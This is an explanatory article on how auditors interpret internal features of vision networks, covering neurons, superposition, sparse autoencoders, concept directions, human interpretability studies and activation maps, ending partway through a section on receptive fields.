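# How far people can understand the internal features of vision networks, and how each feature is linked to the image region behind it

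## What an activation vector is and what it means to understand one

A vision network is a program that learns from example images to do a task such as naming the object in a photograph. It passes an image's pixels through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from those in the layer before it. People can understand the input and output, because pixels are colours and the output is a score for each label, such as "ox" or "fireboat". The layers in between produce long lists of numbers called activation vectors. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), an illustrated guide to one such network, describes these as "unitless numbers" that people cannot easily interpret.

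An auditor is a person who tries to interpret a vision network by inspecting its internal quantities and judging what each one depicts. This matters in practice because the same few general-purpose vision models are now used in clinical decision support and autonomous driving. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that users in these fields often need to know what a model is responding to.

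### One photograph in two kinds of network

A convolutional network might be given a colour photograph of a bird with striped wings, 224 pixels on each side. Every layer runs a fixed set of small detectors, called neurons, across the image. Each neuron multiplies the numbers in a small patch of the previous layer by learned weights and adds up the products. It outputs the total if that is positive and zero otherwise, an operation called the rectified linear unit (ReLU). The weights can be quite easy to interpret. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, whose positive weights are arranged along a curve.

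A layer applies the same neurons at every position, so its output is a block of numbers. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* pictures this block as a cube, with two axes for the position in the image and a third for the channel, or detector. Suppose the grid has 14 by 14 positions and the layer has 512 channels. The column at one position is an activation vector of 512 numbers, one per neuron. The slice at one channel is an activation map, which holds a single neuron's 196 values across the image.

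A vision transformer instead cuts the photograph into squares and treats each square as a language model treats a word (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*). If each square is 16 pixels wide, there are (224 ÷ 16)² = 196 of them. The network multiplies the pixel values of each square by a learned matrix and adds a code for the square's position, which gives one vector per square, called a patch token. It also adds a [CLS] token (for "class"), a vector that starts out identical for every image and summarizes the whole image by the last layer. In the base-sized model, ViT-B/16, twelve layers then update all 197 vectors. Each layer has an attention step, in which every token can draw on every other token, and a small network that processes each token separately.

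In ViT-B/16, every token has 768 numbers, so the 196 patch tokens at one layer hold 196 × 768 = 150,528 numbers. This is the same as the number of pixel values in the 224 × 224 × 3 input image. The twelve layers together hold about 1.8 million numbers per image. An auditor can make an activation map by taking the same coordinate from each patch token and arranging the 196 values on the 14 by 14 grid. But attention mixes information between tokens, so the value at the square showing a bird's wing may also depend on other parts of the image.

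### Why single neurons often mislead

The obvious way to understand an activation vector is to go through its coordinates one at a time and work out what each responds to. This sometimes works, as with the curve detectors, but often it does not. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1, labelled 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Synthetic images optimised to excite the neuron show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate things, which contradicts the idea that it detects a property cats and cars share, such as shininess. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things like this is called polysemantic. Connections between polysemantic neurons are even harder to interpret, because a link between two neurons with five meanings each amounts to 25 links.

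One solution is to look at directions. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons treated as a single quantity, calculated by multiplying each coordinate of the activation vector by a chosen weight and adding the results. A neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. "Feature" is the general word for any single quantity an auditor inspects, but the theoretical literature also uses it for the property of the input that the network represents. The next few paragraphs use it in that second sense.

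A meaningful direction can fail to line up with a neuron simply because the features have been rotated. If two features are stored on two neurons, one each, and both directions are turned by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features. The directions are still at right angles, and turning them back restores the original. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use this case to show that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are no more features than neurons. This matters most for transformers. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, observe that in some representations one could mix the coordinates, undo the mixing in the next layer's weights, and have the same network. They count a transformer's running token vectors among these representations, so there is no particular reason to expect an individual coordinate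 there to be meaningful. Convolutional channels differ because the ReLU acts on each one separately, which encourages features to line up with them.

The more interesting explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more features than it has neurons by storing them along overlapping directions. This could work even with a single neuron. Suppose stripes push its value up and wheels push it down, so that a positive value means stripes and a negative value means wheels. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel and the image appears to contain neither. Little is lost if the features are rare. If each appears independently in 1% of images, both appear in one image in 10,000, and about 99% of each feature's variance is recovered, according to the formula that Shi and colleagues derive for this case.

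With many neurons, many more directions can be nearly at right angles than exactly so. In 768 dimensions, at most 768 directions can be exactly at right angles. The Welch bound, a classical result that Shi and colleagues review, sets a minimum for the largest overlap between any two directions. For 7,680 directions in 768 dimensions, that minimum is a cosine of about 0.034, or an angle of roughly 88 degrees. Because the directions overlap, activating one feature also slightly changes the readings along the others, which is called interference.

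The evidence for superposition in real vision networks is inconclusive. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in very small networks trained on synthetic data, where five features shared two dimensions once the features became rare enough, but they said it is unclear what carries over to real networks. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, found directions in an image classifier that scored as more interpretable than its neurons on an automated measure. Superposition would explain this result, but so would plain rotation. Either explanation gives the auditor reason to look beyond single neurons.

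### The sparse autoencoder

If the useful directions are unknown, something has to find them. The most popular tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that learns to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a paper on language models whose method vision researchers have since adopted, write the standard version in two lines. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list $z$, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

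$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

The matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$ are what the SAE learns. Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a direction in activation space, and that direction together with its value in $z$ is a dictionary feature. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $z$, which pushes most of them to zero. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of this effect.

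An example with three-number vectors shows the purpose of the penalty. Suppose the dictionary has four entries: fur (1, 0, 0), wheel (0, 1, 0), sky (0, 0, 1) and stripes (0.6, 0.8, 0). The names are for convenience, since a real SAE supplies only the directions. The encoder uses the same four directions, with all offsets zero. For the activation vector (1.2, 1.6, 0), the encoder's values are 1.2 for fur, 1.6 for wheel, 0 for sky, and 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.0 for stripes. Multiplying each direction by its value and adding the results gives (2.4, 3.2, 0), twice the original vector. Using stripes alone gives 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.2, 1.6, 0), which matches the original exactly.

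Fur at 1.2 plus wheel at 1.6 also reproduces the vector exactly, so the three numbers alone can't show which description is right. The method chooses stripes because the penalty is 2.0λ for stripes alone and 2.8λ for the pair. That choice would be wrong for a photograph of a furry wheel. The method assumes that the description with fewer features is usually the true one.

The penalty also does some damage. With λ = 0.4, the lowest loss in the toy case comes at a stripes value of 1.8, because shrinking the entry saves more in penalty than it costs in error. Gao and colleagues avoid this with the TopK variant, which keeps the K largest entries, sets the rest to zero, and drops the penalty:

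$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre})), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2$$

With K = 1, it returns stripes at 2.0. It also lets the user set the number of active entries directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it. Colin and colleagues use K = 38 and, for models with 768-number tokens, a dictionary of 7,680 entries. Each patch token becomes 38 active entries, so an auditor examining 196 tokens has 7,448 values to consider instead of 150,528.

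A dictionary is progress only if people can understand its entries. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) stress that this is not guaranteed, even when the dictionary is sparse and nearly orthogonal.

### Where a feature fires and what it responds to

If one dictionary feature's activation map for the bird photograph is bright over the wing and dark everywhere else, the auditor knows where the feature fires but not what it responds to. The same patch of image is a wing, a set of black and white stripes, a feathery texture, an area of high contrast, and a curved edge against the sky. A feature for any of these could produce the same map on this photograph, so the auditor needs other images to tell them apart. For example, a stripe feature should fire on a zebra but not on the plain white wing of a gull, while a wing feature should fire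 on the gull's wing but not on the zebra.

This confusion is common in work on attribution maps, the heatmaps that score how much each part of an image contributed to a result. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) objects that such maps leave people to guess what the model picked up in the highlighted region. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) gives an example from bird classification, where the heatmaps usually land on the head or upper body whatever the species, and so look almost identical whether colour, texture or shape drove the decision. People can easily guess wrong. In *Visual-TCAV* (2024), a network labels an ox "dalmatian", and a "spotted" concept accounts for more than half of the dalmatian score, but a heatmap on the ox's body would have looked sensible.

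More evidence can narrow the guess. *This Looks Like Those* (2023) shows the viewer several example regions instead of one, so their similarities can suggest the property, though the viewer still has to name it. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) changes hue, contrast, saturation, shape and texture separately to see which of them matters. In the bird example, an auditor might paint out the stripes but leave the wing, and a collapse in the activation would show that "wing" was the wrong description.

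### Three ways to show understanding

An auditor who claims to understand a feature should be able to do something with the claim. Researchers have settled on three tasks.

The oldest of these tests of understanding is picking the right image. In the forced-choice version that Klindt and colleagues describe, a person studies nine images that activate a feature strongly and nine that activate it least, then decides which of two new images also activates it strongly. A person who guesses would be right 50% of the time on average.

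Colin and colleagues define the other two, localizability and semanticity. Localizability is how well people can point to where a feature will fire in an image they have not seen before. Semanticity is how well people's written descriptions fit the feature and agree with one another. People may be able to predict where a feature will fire without being able to describe it, or the reverse.

The tasks treat a half-right answer differently, as the striped wing shows. Suppose the feature responds to stripes but the auditor believes it responds to wings. If the auditor has to choose between a striped woodpecker and a truck, they pick the woodpecker, which is correct. If they have to click on the part of the image the feature responds to, they click on the woodpecker's striped wing and are correct again. The mistake would show only in a picture that separates stripes from wings, such as one of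 a zebra standing next to a gull. A written description would expose it immediately, since "wing" and "stripes" are different words, but someone would then have to judge whether the description fits the feature.

All three tasks concern what a feature depicts. Whether the network uses the feature to reach its answer is a separate question. Shi and colleagues accept that the network uses a feature only with evidence from interventions, in which someone alters the feature and the network's behaviour changes through the expected route.

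### The auditor's steps

In practice the work runs in this order.

1. **Choose what to inspect.** The auditor picks a layer and then a neuron, a direction or a dictionary feature in it. Nobody can look at all of them, so Colin and colleagues, for example, keep the three features that matter most to the network's prediction on each of a fixed set of images.
2. **Find the image region.** The activation map gives a first answer, and an attribution map can trace the activation back towards the pixels.
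3. **Gather evidence about the property.** This usually means top images (those in a dataset that activate the feature most), feature visualisations (synthetic images optimised to activate it), and edited images. For their curve detectors Olah and colleagues went further: they drew artificial curves, rotated real ones until the neuron fell silent, and read the weights.
4. **Write a description.** It should name the property as well as the object it sits on, and it should list separate meanings separately if the feature is polysemantic.
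5. **Test the description on new images.** These must be images that played no part in writing it, and they should include cases where the rival descriptions disagree, such as the zebra and the gull. If the description fails, the auditor goes back to the evidence.

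## Choosing what to inspect: neurons, directions or dictionary features

After choosing a layer, an auditor can inspect four kinds of thing in it: single neurons, directions fitted to a concept the auditor already has in mind, directions that a factorisation finds in a set of images, and the dictionary features of a sparse autoencoder. This choice limits the rest of the audit, because something that responds to three unrelated things has no single good description, however carefully the auditor inspects it.

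### Single neurons

Neurons take no extra work to obtain because the network already defines them. Two auditors who look up neuron 53 in the same layer see the same quantity, and there is no second model to introduce its own errors. A layer's neurons together make up its activation vector, so they leave nothing out.

Many neurons are polysemantic, and they can explain a network less well than even very simple alternatives. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares them with principal components, the perpendicular directions along which a layer's activations vary most. In AlexNet, an early image classifier, the neurons' explanations were less complete and harder to interpret than those from principal components. Neurons are an even weaker choice in transformers, where there is little reason to expect a single coordinate of a token to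 mean anything.

### Directions for a concept named in advance

An auditor often has a specific question, such as whether a network that recognises zebras responds to stripes. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, answer such questions with a concept activation vector (CAV), a direction fitted to examples. The auditor runs photographs of striped things and random photographs through the network and records the activations at one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. The CAV is the vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side. Some of the experiments used only 30 photographs of a concept, found with a search engine.

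The CAV then shows what happens to the network's answer when the activations move towards the concept. For an image $x$ with activations $f(x)$, a score $h_k$ for class $k$, and a CAV $v$ of length 1, the sensitivity is

$$S(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v$$

S is the rate at which the class score rises as the activations shift along $v$. For example, if the gradient is (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and the stripes direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), then S = 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, so a small shift along the stripes direction raises the zebra score. The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the fraction of zebra images for which S is positive. Kim and colleagues found that stripes mattered for zebras and redness for fire engines, as expected.

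A CAV can be meaningless, since Kim and colleagues warn that even a random set of photographs yields one. They flatten a convolutional layer into one long vector, so a layer with 14 by 14 positions and 512 channels gives 100,352 numbers per image. In that many dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always split 60 images into any two groups. The classifier's success in separating stripes from random photographs is therefore no evidence that the network represents stripes. To guard against this, they refit the CAV, typically 500 times, against different random photographs, and keep the concept only if its TCAV scores differ consistently from 0.5.

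This test guards against noise but not against a badly chosen set of examples. If most of the striped photographs show clothing, the direction may represent clothing. Sorting new images by their similarity to the CAV can expose this. When Kim and colleagues sorted photographs of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, so the direction represented something related to suits or ties.

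A CAV gives the auditor a named direction from the start, but it can only find concepts that somebody thought to look for and could illustrate with photographs.

### Directions found by factorisation

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, remove the need for labelled examples of each concept. They start with the images that the network assigns to one class, including those it gets wrong, because an auditor who looks only at correct answers may miss the network's biases. They cut these images into crops, resize the crops, and record one activation vector for each. Stacking the vectors gives a matrix $A$ with one row per crop. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) then approximates $A$ by the product of two smaller matrices:

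$$(U, W) = \underset{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0}{\arg\min}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A - U W^\top \rVert_F^2$$

The expression on the right is half the sum of the squared errors over all the entries. Each column of $W$ is a direction, and each row of $U$ lists how much of every direction one crop contains. Suppose the direction (1, 0, 1) stands for a saw blade and (0, 2, 0) stands for jeans. A crop with activations (1, 2, 1) then contains one unit of each. NMF allows no negative numbers, so it can only describe a crop by adding directions together. A person would struggle to picture a description that used subtraction, such as a lot of tree minus some grass.

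For the class "chain saw", CRAFT produced directions that seem to represent the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. CRAFT can also help explain mistakes, such as when a network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel". The two most influential directions represented dirt, which is common in photographs of shovels, and ski pants, which people often wear to clear snow.

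Sometimes a direction mixes several things because the network has already merged them by that layer. In that case, Fel and colleagues take the 10% of crops that activate it most and factorise them again at an earlier layer. They rank the directions by how much of the variation in the class score each accounts for (its Sobol index), which avoids noisy gradients. When they tested whether explanations help people predict a network's output, CRAFT significantly improved people's predictions in two of three scenarios.

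CRAFT gives the auditor a short list for one class, but it must be run again for each new class. It also requires activations that are never negative. Layers that end in a ReLU meet this requirement, but a transformer's token vectors generally do not.

### Dictionary features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a single large dictionary for all kinds of images, which yields thousands of unnamed candidate features. It has become the usual choice for transformers because it needs no list of concepts and accepts negative activations.

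The auditor still has to decide which vectors to train the SAE on, and this choice matters for linking features to image regions. Many vision SAEs learn from [CLS] tokens, so each feature has one value for the whole image and no activation map. Colin and colleagues (2026) train theirs on all the patch tokens, which gives each feature a value at every patch.

### Do people find dictionary features easier to understand?

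*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence from human participants. It compared neurons with directions from CRAFT in two convolutional classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. For each of 80 neurons in each network, the researchers took the 300 images that activate it most, learned ten directions from the whole layer's activations on those images, and kept the direction that was strongest on the most images. If a neuron responds to both cat faces and car fronts, the matching direction should isolate one of them.

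The researchers recruited 481 people for three experiments. Each participant took the forced-choice test, with nine top images and nine contrasting ones, on neurons only or on directions only. The original design could let people answer correctly without understanding the feature. For example, if the top images all showed fish and the contrasting images all showed dogs, they could pick the new photograph of a fish. The second and third experiments therefore drew the contrasting images from matching categories. The table gives the share of correct answers.

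| Network and design | Neurons | Dictionary features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original design | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

All three differences are statistically significant, and the gap in ResNet50 nearly doubled once the shortcut was harder to use. Dictionary features became easier to recognise in deeper layers of both networks, while neurons showed no significant trend. The network's answers also depended on the dictionary features at least as much as on the neurons, so the gain in clarity did not come from picking features that don't affect its answers.

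The choice of feature can even change which network looks easier to understand. Judged by neurons, ResNet50 and VGG16 were indistinguishable. Judged by dictionary features, ResNet50 was ahead. Colin and colleagues (2024) explain this by how widely each network spreads a direction $d$ over its $p$ neurons, which they measure with the Hoyer index:

$$H(d) = \frac{\sqrt{p} - \lVert d\rVert_1 / \lVert d\rVert_2}{\sqrt{p} - 1}$$

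A direction scores 1 if it lies on one neuron, such as (1, 0, 0, 0), and 0 if it is spread evenly over all neurons, such as (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The average score was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16. This modest difference fits the idea that looking at single neurons underestimates how interpretable ResNet50's features are.

This is good evidence for dictionary features but not for SAEs, because Colin and colleagues used NMF instead. They chose it partly because it is more stable and partly because an SAE can learn directions with negative entries, which activations after a ReLU can never have. They also learned each small dictionary from one neuron's top images, whereas an SAE learns from all of the layer's activations. They concede that matching the categories only partly removed the shortcut.

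For SAEs, much of the evidence rests on automated scores. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, define a MonoSemanticity score, which measures how alike the images are that activate a feature. For images $n$ and $m$, let $s_{nm}$ be the cosine similarity of the vectors that a separate network, DINOv2, computes for them. Let $\tilde a_n$ be the feature's activation on image $n$, rescaled so that the lowest value in the dataset is 0 and the highest is 1. The score is the average similarity over all pairs, weighted by the two activations:

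$$MS = \frac{\sum_{n \ne m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \ne m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}$$

The formula printed in the paper can't have produced the reported scores, because it divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. Under this formula, a feature that fires on 50 of 50,000 images could score at most about one millionth, but some of the reported scores are close to 1.

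Pach and colleagues checked the score against human judgment by showing 71 people pairs of image sets, each set from one feature, and asking which set was more focused on a single thing. Over 1,000 questions, the majority answer agreed with the score 79.0% of the time. Agreement was 55.7%, close to chance, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. The score can be used to distinguish a very coherent feature from an incoherent one, but small differences in it mean little.

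Pach and colleagues then applied the score to CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The best original neuron in each layer scored 0.01. An SAE with no more features than the layer had neurons reached between 0.57 and 0.73, and one 64 times as large reached 1.00.

These numbers overstate the advantage of SAEs for two reasons. First, they are the best scores in each dictionary, and a larger dictionary has more chances to produce a high one. A feature that fires on just two nearly identical photographs would score close to 1. Second, the rescaling puts neurons at a disadvantage. If a neuron's values spread evenly on both sides of zero, a typical image ends up near 0.5 after rescaling, so a pair of ordinary images has a weight of about 0.25, against 1 for the strongest pair. Ordinary images are so numerous that they outweigh the top ones, and the score falls to roughly the similarity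 of any two photographs. Part of the gap therefore reflects how rarely SAE features fire, and a person looking at a neuron's top images might see more order than a score of 0.01 suggests.

Chiaburu and colleagues give another reason for caution. They found that the usual measures of SAE quality, including the MonoSemanticity score, did not correlate with each other or with an automated test of written explanations that they had checked in a user study.

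### Splitting, absorption and composition

Some faults of SAEs come directly from the pressure to use few dictionary entries. Researchers know these faults mainly from language models, but the arithmetic is the same for images.

Suppose a layer represents "red" as (1, 0) and "ball" as (0, 1), so that a red ball gives (1, 1). Using separate dictionary entries for "red" and "ball" gives a sparsity penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single "red ball" entry, pointing along (0.71, 0.71), reproduces the same vector with a value of 1.41, so the penalty is 1.41. If red balls are common, the SAE reduces its loss by adding that entry. This is called feature composition, and it could lead an auditor to report a red-ball detector in a network that handles colour and shape separately. The TopK version has no sparsity penalty, but the combined entry still takes up one of its K places instead of two.

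Feature absorption is harder to spot. Let (1, 0) now stand for "bird" and (0, 1) for the markings of a woodpecker. A "woodpecker" entry along (0.71, 0.71) covers both parts with one active entry instead of two, so the "bird" entry stays at zero whenever a woodpecker appears. The top images for the "bird" entry all show birds, so "bird" looks like a perfect description, even though the entry misses all woodpeckers. An auditor can catch this by testing a description on many subtypes of the thing it names.

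As the dictionary grows, one entry for stripes may become separate entries for zebras, tigers and striped shirts, which is called feature splitting. None of these entries is wrong, but the number of features an auditor counts in a network depends partly on the dictionary size someone chose. Dictionary size also affects how well features match human-annotated concepts.

Matryoshka SAEs partly solve this problem. In the version that Pach and colleagues use, the first 1/16 of the dictionary entries must reconstruct the activation vector on their own, and so must the first 3/16, the first 7/16 and the whole dictionary. If "bird" is in the first group and "woodpecker" is in a later one, "bird" still has to fire on woodpeckers, because the first group must reconstruct the activation vectors of woodpecker images without the later entries. Matryoshka SAEs had better MonoSemanticity scores overall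 than standard SAEs.

### Would another training run find the same features?

An SAE starts from random numbers set by a seed, and a different seed leads to a different dictionary. Colin and colleagues (2026) measured how much the dictionary changes in six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B learned from labelled images, CLIP and SigLIP from images with captions, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 from images alone. For each network, they trained a second SAE with a new seed and looked for a counterpart to every original feature. They counted two features as a match if the cosine between their directions exceeded 0.5.

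The share of features with a match was 83.7% in DINOv2, 80.4% in ViT-B, 76.6% in SigLIP, 64.6% in ViT-S, 50.7% in DINOv3 and 50.1% in CLIP. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, so some of these matches are loose. But they are not just the result of having many directions to choose from, because the closest of 7,680 random directions in 768 dimensions to any given one would typically have a cosine of only about 0.13.

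However, unstable features seem no harder for people to understand than stable ones. When Colin and colleagues kept only the features with a match, the human pointing scores of the six networks changed by at most 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only CLIP and DINOv3, which had been 0.001 apart, swapped places in the ranking.

I think this is a fair reply for someone comparing whole networks, but it does little for someone writing a report on one feature.

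In CLIP, about half the SAE features that a report might discuss would have no counterpart in an SAE trained from a different seed. An easy precaution is to train a second SAE and keep the features that appear in both.

### Do SAEs beat random directions?

It is also unclear whether training the dictionary achieves anything. Similar photographs have similar activation vectors, so even a random direction will tend to rank them near each other. An auditor who sees nine similar top images may be seeing this general structure rather than anything the SAE learned. Papers from 2026 have compared SAEs with random baselines for this reason, and Chiaburu and colleagues cite Korznikov and colleagues (2026) among five recent works that find SAE concepts fragile or unreliable.

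Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) made a comparison of this kind in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, and the results favoured SAEs. They used WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree of categories, to test whether features in DINOv2 capture groups such as whales or woodwind instruments. For each feature, they listed the image classes on which it fires, found the smallest WordNet category that contains them all, and calculated what fraction of that category's classes the feature covers. Across all 40 layers, 479 of 491,520 SAE features covered more than 99% of their category, compared with 6 of 491,520 random directions and none of the 61,440 original neurons.

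That is a large advantage over chance, although it involves only about one SAE feature in a thousand. The measure counts only WordNet categories, so a good stripe feature could easily fail it, while a feature that fires on a single class passes automatically. Random directions are also a fairly weak baseline. A stricter test would compare against an SAE whose dictionary is fixed at random while the rest is trained, so that the baseline also benefits from sparsity.

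Defenders of dictionary features can also point to interventions. Pach and colleagues inserted an SAE between CLIP's image encoder and the language model in LLaVA, a system that answers questions about images. By setting one dictionary feature to a chosen value at every token, they could make a concept appear in LLaVA's answers or suppress it. This shows that the rest of the system responds to the feature, which can't be established just by finding that the images that activate it most strongly are similar.

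### Concepts that are not single directions

SAEs rely on the assumption that each concept has its own direction. Chiaburu and colleagues cite research against this assumption, including cases where a concept takes up several dimensions.

For example, a network might store the angle θ of a set of stripes as the pair (cos θ, sin θ), which traces a circle as the stripes turn. Reading the pair along one direction, at angle φ, gives cos(θ − φ). This value is the same for stripes 30 degrees to either side of φ, so no single direction can recover the angle. An SAE could cover the circle with eight features, each for a narrow range of angles. An auditor could describe each one correctly without noticing that together they represent one continuous quantity. Those descriptions would still be useful, but the auditor would have to examine related features together to see the circle.

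### What the dictionary leaves out

Everything above concerns only the part of the activation vector that the SAE describes. For ViT-B, the SAE replaces the original numbers with about 5% as many, or 7,448 active values per image. R² measures the fraction of the variance in the original vectors that can be reconstructed from these values. In the SAEs that Colin and colleagues (2026) trained, R² was about 0.72 for ViT-B, 0.71 for ViT-S and 0.73 for CLIP, which leaves over a quarter of the variance undescribed. It was higher for DINOv2 (0.80), DINOv3 (0.82) and SigLIP (0.90). Better reconstruction did not make features easier to understand, since SigLIP's were among the hardest for people to locate.

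R² can't show whether the missing quarter is noise, because it gives little weight to rare features. Suppose two features each have a value of 1 when present and 0 otherwise. One is present in half of all tokens and the other in one token per thousand. Their variances are 0.25 and about 0.001, so losing the rare feature lowers R² by about 250 times less. Yet the rare feature may be the one the auditor most needs to see, for example if it marks an unusual tumour.

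Olson and colleagues tested how much useful information SAE features retain by training linear classifiers on SAE features from DINOv2's [CLS] token and comparing them with classifiers trained on the original vector. The SAE had been trained only on photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, and its effect on accuracy depended on the kind of image. With SAE features, accuracy rose slightly on ordinary ImageNet photographs, from 83.2% to 83.8%. It also rose from 62.2% to 63.4% on pencil sketches and from 58.2% to 61.8% on a set of especially hard photographs, but fell from 75.2% to 66.3% on paintings, cartoons and sculptures of the same kinds of object.

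An auditor can check a particular case by replacing the activation vectors with the dictionary's reconstructions of them and running the rest of the network. If the answer changes, the original answer depended partly on something the dictionary does not describe.

### Sampling features fairly

A dictionary with 7,680 entries is too large to inspect by hand, and how an auditor samples it can decide the result. Auditors who pick examples by hand tend to choose attractive ones. Uniform random sampling avoids that bias, but it may select many features that hardly affect the network's answers, and it doesn't ensure that samples from two networks cover similar material.

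Colin and colleagues (2026) instead select features using the same set of images for every network. They group ImageNet's 1,000 labels into 559 broader classes and draw one random image from each. They keep the three most important features for each image, which gives 559 × 3 = 1,677 trials per network.

They measure importance by gradient times input. For a feature with value $z_k$ and a class score $h$, this is

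$$I_k = z_k \, \frac{\partial h}{\partial z_k}$$

A feature with a value of 5 and a gradient of 0.05 scores 0.25 when the two are multiplied, while one with a value of 2 and a gradient of 0.3 scores 0.6. The second feature matters more, despite its weaker activation, because the class score is more sensitive to it. If the class score were a weighted sum of the features, this product would be exactly what each feature adds to it.

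They also exclude dense features, which fire on more than 10% of patch tokens. With 38 of 7,680 entries active at a time, the average feature fires on about 0.5% of tokens, so the cutoff is around 20 times the average. The rule removed between 7 and 90 candidates per network. Excluding dense features makes the pointing task more sensible, since a feature that fires nearly everywhere has no particular location, but these features may still be important to the network's computation.

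Some features ranked in the top three for many images, so there were fewer than 1,677 distinct features, ranging from 545 in CLIP to 1,305 in ViT-B. The results cover the features that networks use most on everyday photographs, and most of each dictionary remains untested. An auditor of a medical system should use medical images as the fixed set and include cases the system got wrong, for the reason Fel and colleagues give.

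With a limited number of human judgments, a study can test many features briefly or a few thoroughly. Colin and colleagues ran a pilot on 80 neurons from DINOv2 and used the average score from the full data, 0.5555, as the reference. They then resampled the data 200 times to imitate smaller studies. The standard deviation of the average across resamples was 0.029 with 10 neurons, 0.014 with 30 and 0.006 with 60. With all 80 neurons, it was 0.038 for one image and one trial per neuron, 0.028 for three trials on that image, and 0.008 for ten images with one trial each.

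The researchers concluded that testing more features is better than testing each one more often. The numbers alone are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because the designs did not all use the same number of judgments and because 60 of the 80 neurons are bound to resemble the full set. A better argument is that the 80 neurons represent thousands of others, and more trials on the same 80 can't show whether they were typical.

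The pilot also gives a rough estimate of how many features a study needs. A standard deviation of 0.029 for an average over 10 neurons implies that single neurons have a standard deviation of about 0.1. A random sample of 100 neurons would give a network's average to within about 0.01, and halving that error would take 400. SAE features may vary more or less than neurons, so an auditor should first measure their spread in a small pilot. To judge one particular feature, an auditor needs repeated trials on that feature with different images, because testing more features doesn't help.

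## Reading the image region off the activation map

Once an auditor has chosen a feature, they need to know which part of a photograph it responds to. The activation map is a quick way to find out.

1. Run the photograph through the network and take the feature's activation map. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, called conv5, this is a grid of 13 by 13 values.
2. Enlarge the map to the size of the photograph. The usual method, bilinear interpolation, blends neighbouring values, so a pixel halfway between a 0 and an 8 gets a 4.
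3. Choose a threshold and keep only the pixels above it.
4. Show the photograph with everything else darkened.

The threshold has to suit the feature. In *Improving Transparency of Deep Neural Inference Process*, Kuwajima, Tanaka and Okutomi (2019) found that the most common activation in CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet, was 0 in channel 94 and 38 in channel 22. A threshold of 30 would therefore highlight ordinary values of channel 22. The auditor also has to decide whether to set the threshold from one photograph or from the whole dataset. A threshold set at half the photograph's maximum activation always highlights some region, even when the feature barely fired. A threshold fixed across the dataset correctly leaves such a photograph blank.

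The enlarged map looks much more precise than it is. It has only 169 values for AlexNet's input image of 227 by 227 pixels, or one value for about every 305 pixels. The smooth outline comes entirely from interpolation. Each value also depends on a much larger area of the image than the square where it appears.

### The theoretical receptive field

The theoretical receptive field is the set of pixels that could possibly influence one activation. In a convolutional network, its width follows from two properties of each layer: the width $k$ of its kernel (the patch of the previous layer that a neuron looks at) and its stride $s$ (how far the kernel moves between one position and the next). Let $r$ be the width of the receptive field in pixels and $j$ the distance in pixels between neighbouring grid positions. Both start at 1, and each layer $l$ updates them as follows:

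$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\,j_{l-1}, \qquad j_l = j_{l-1}\,s_l$$

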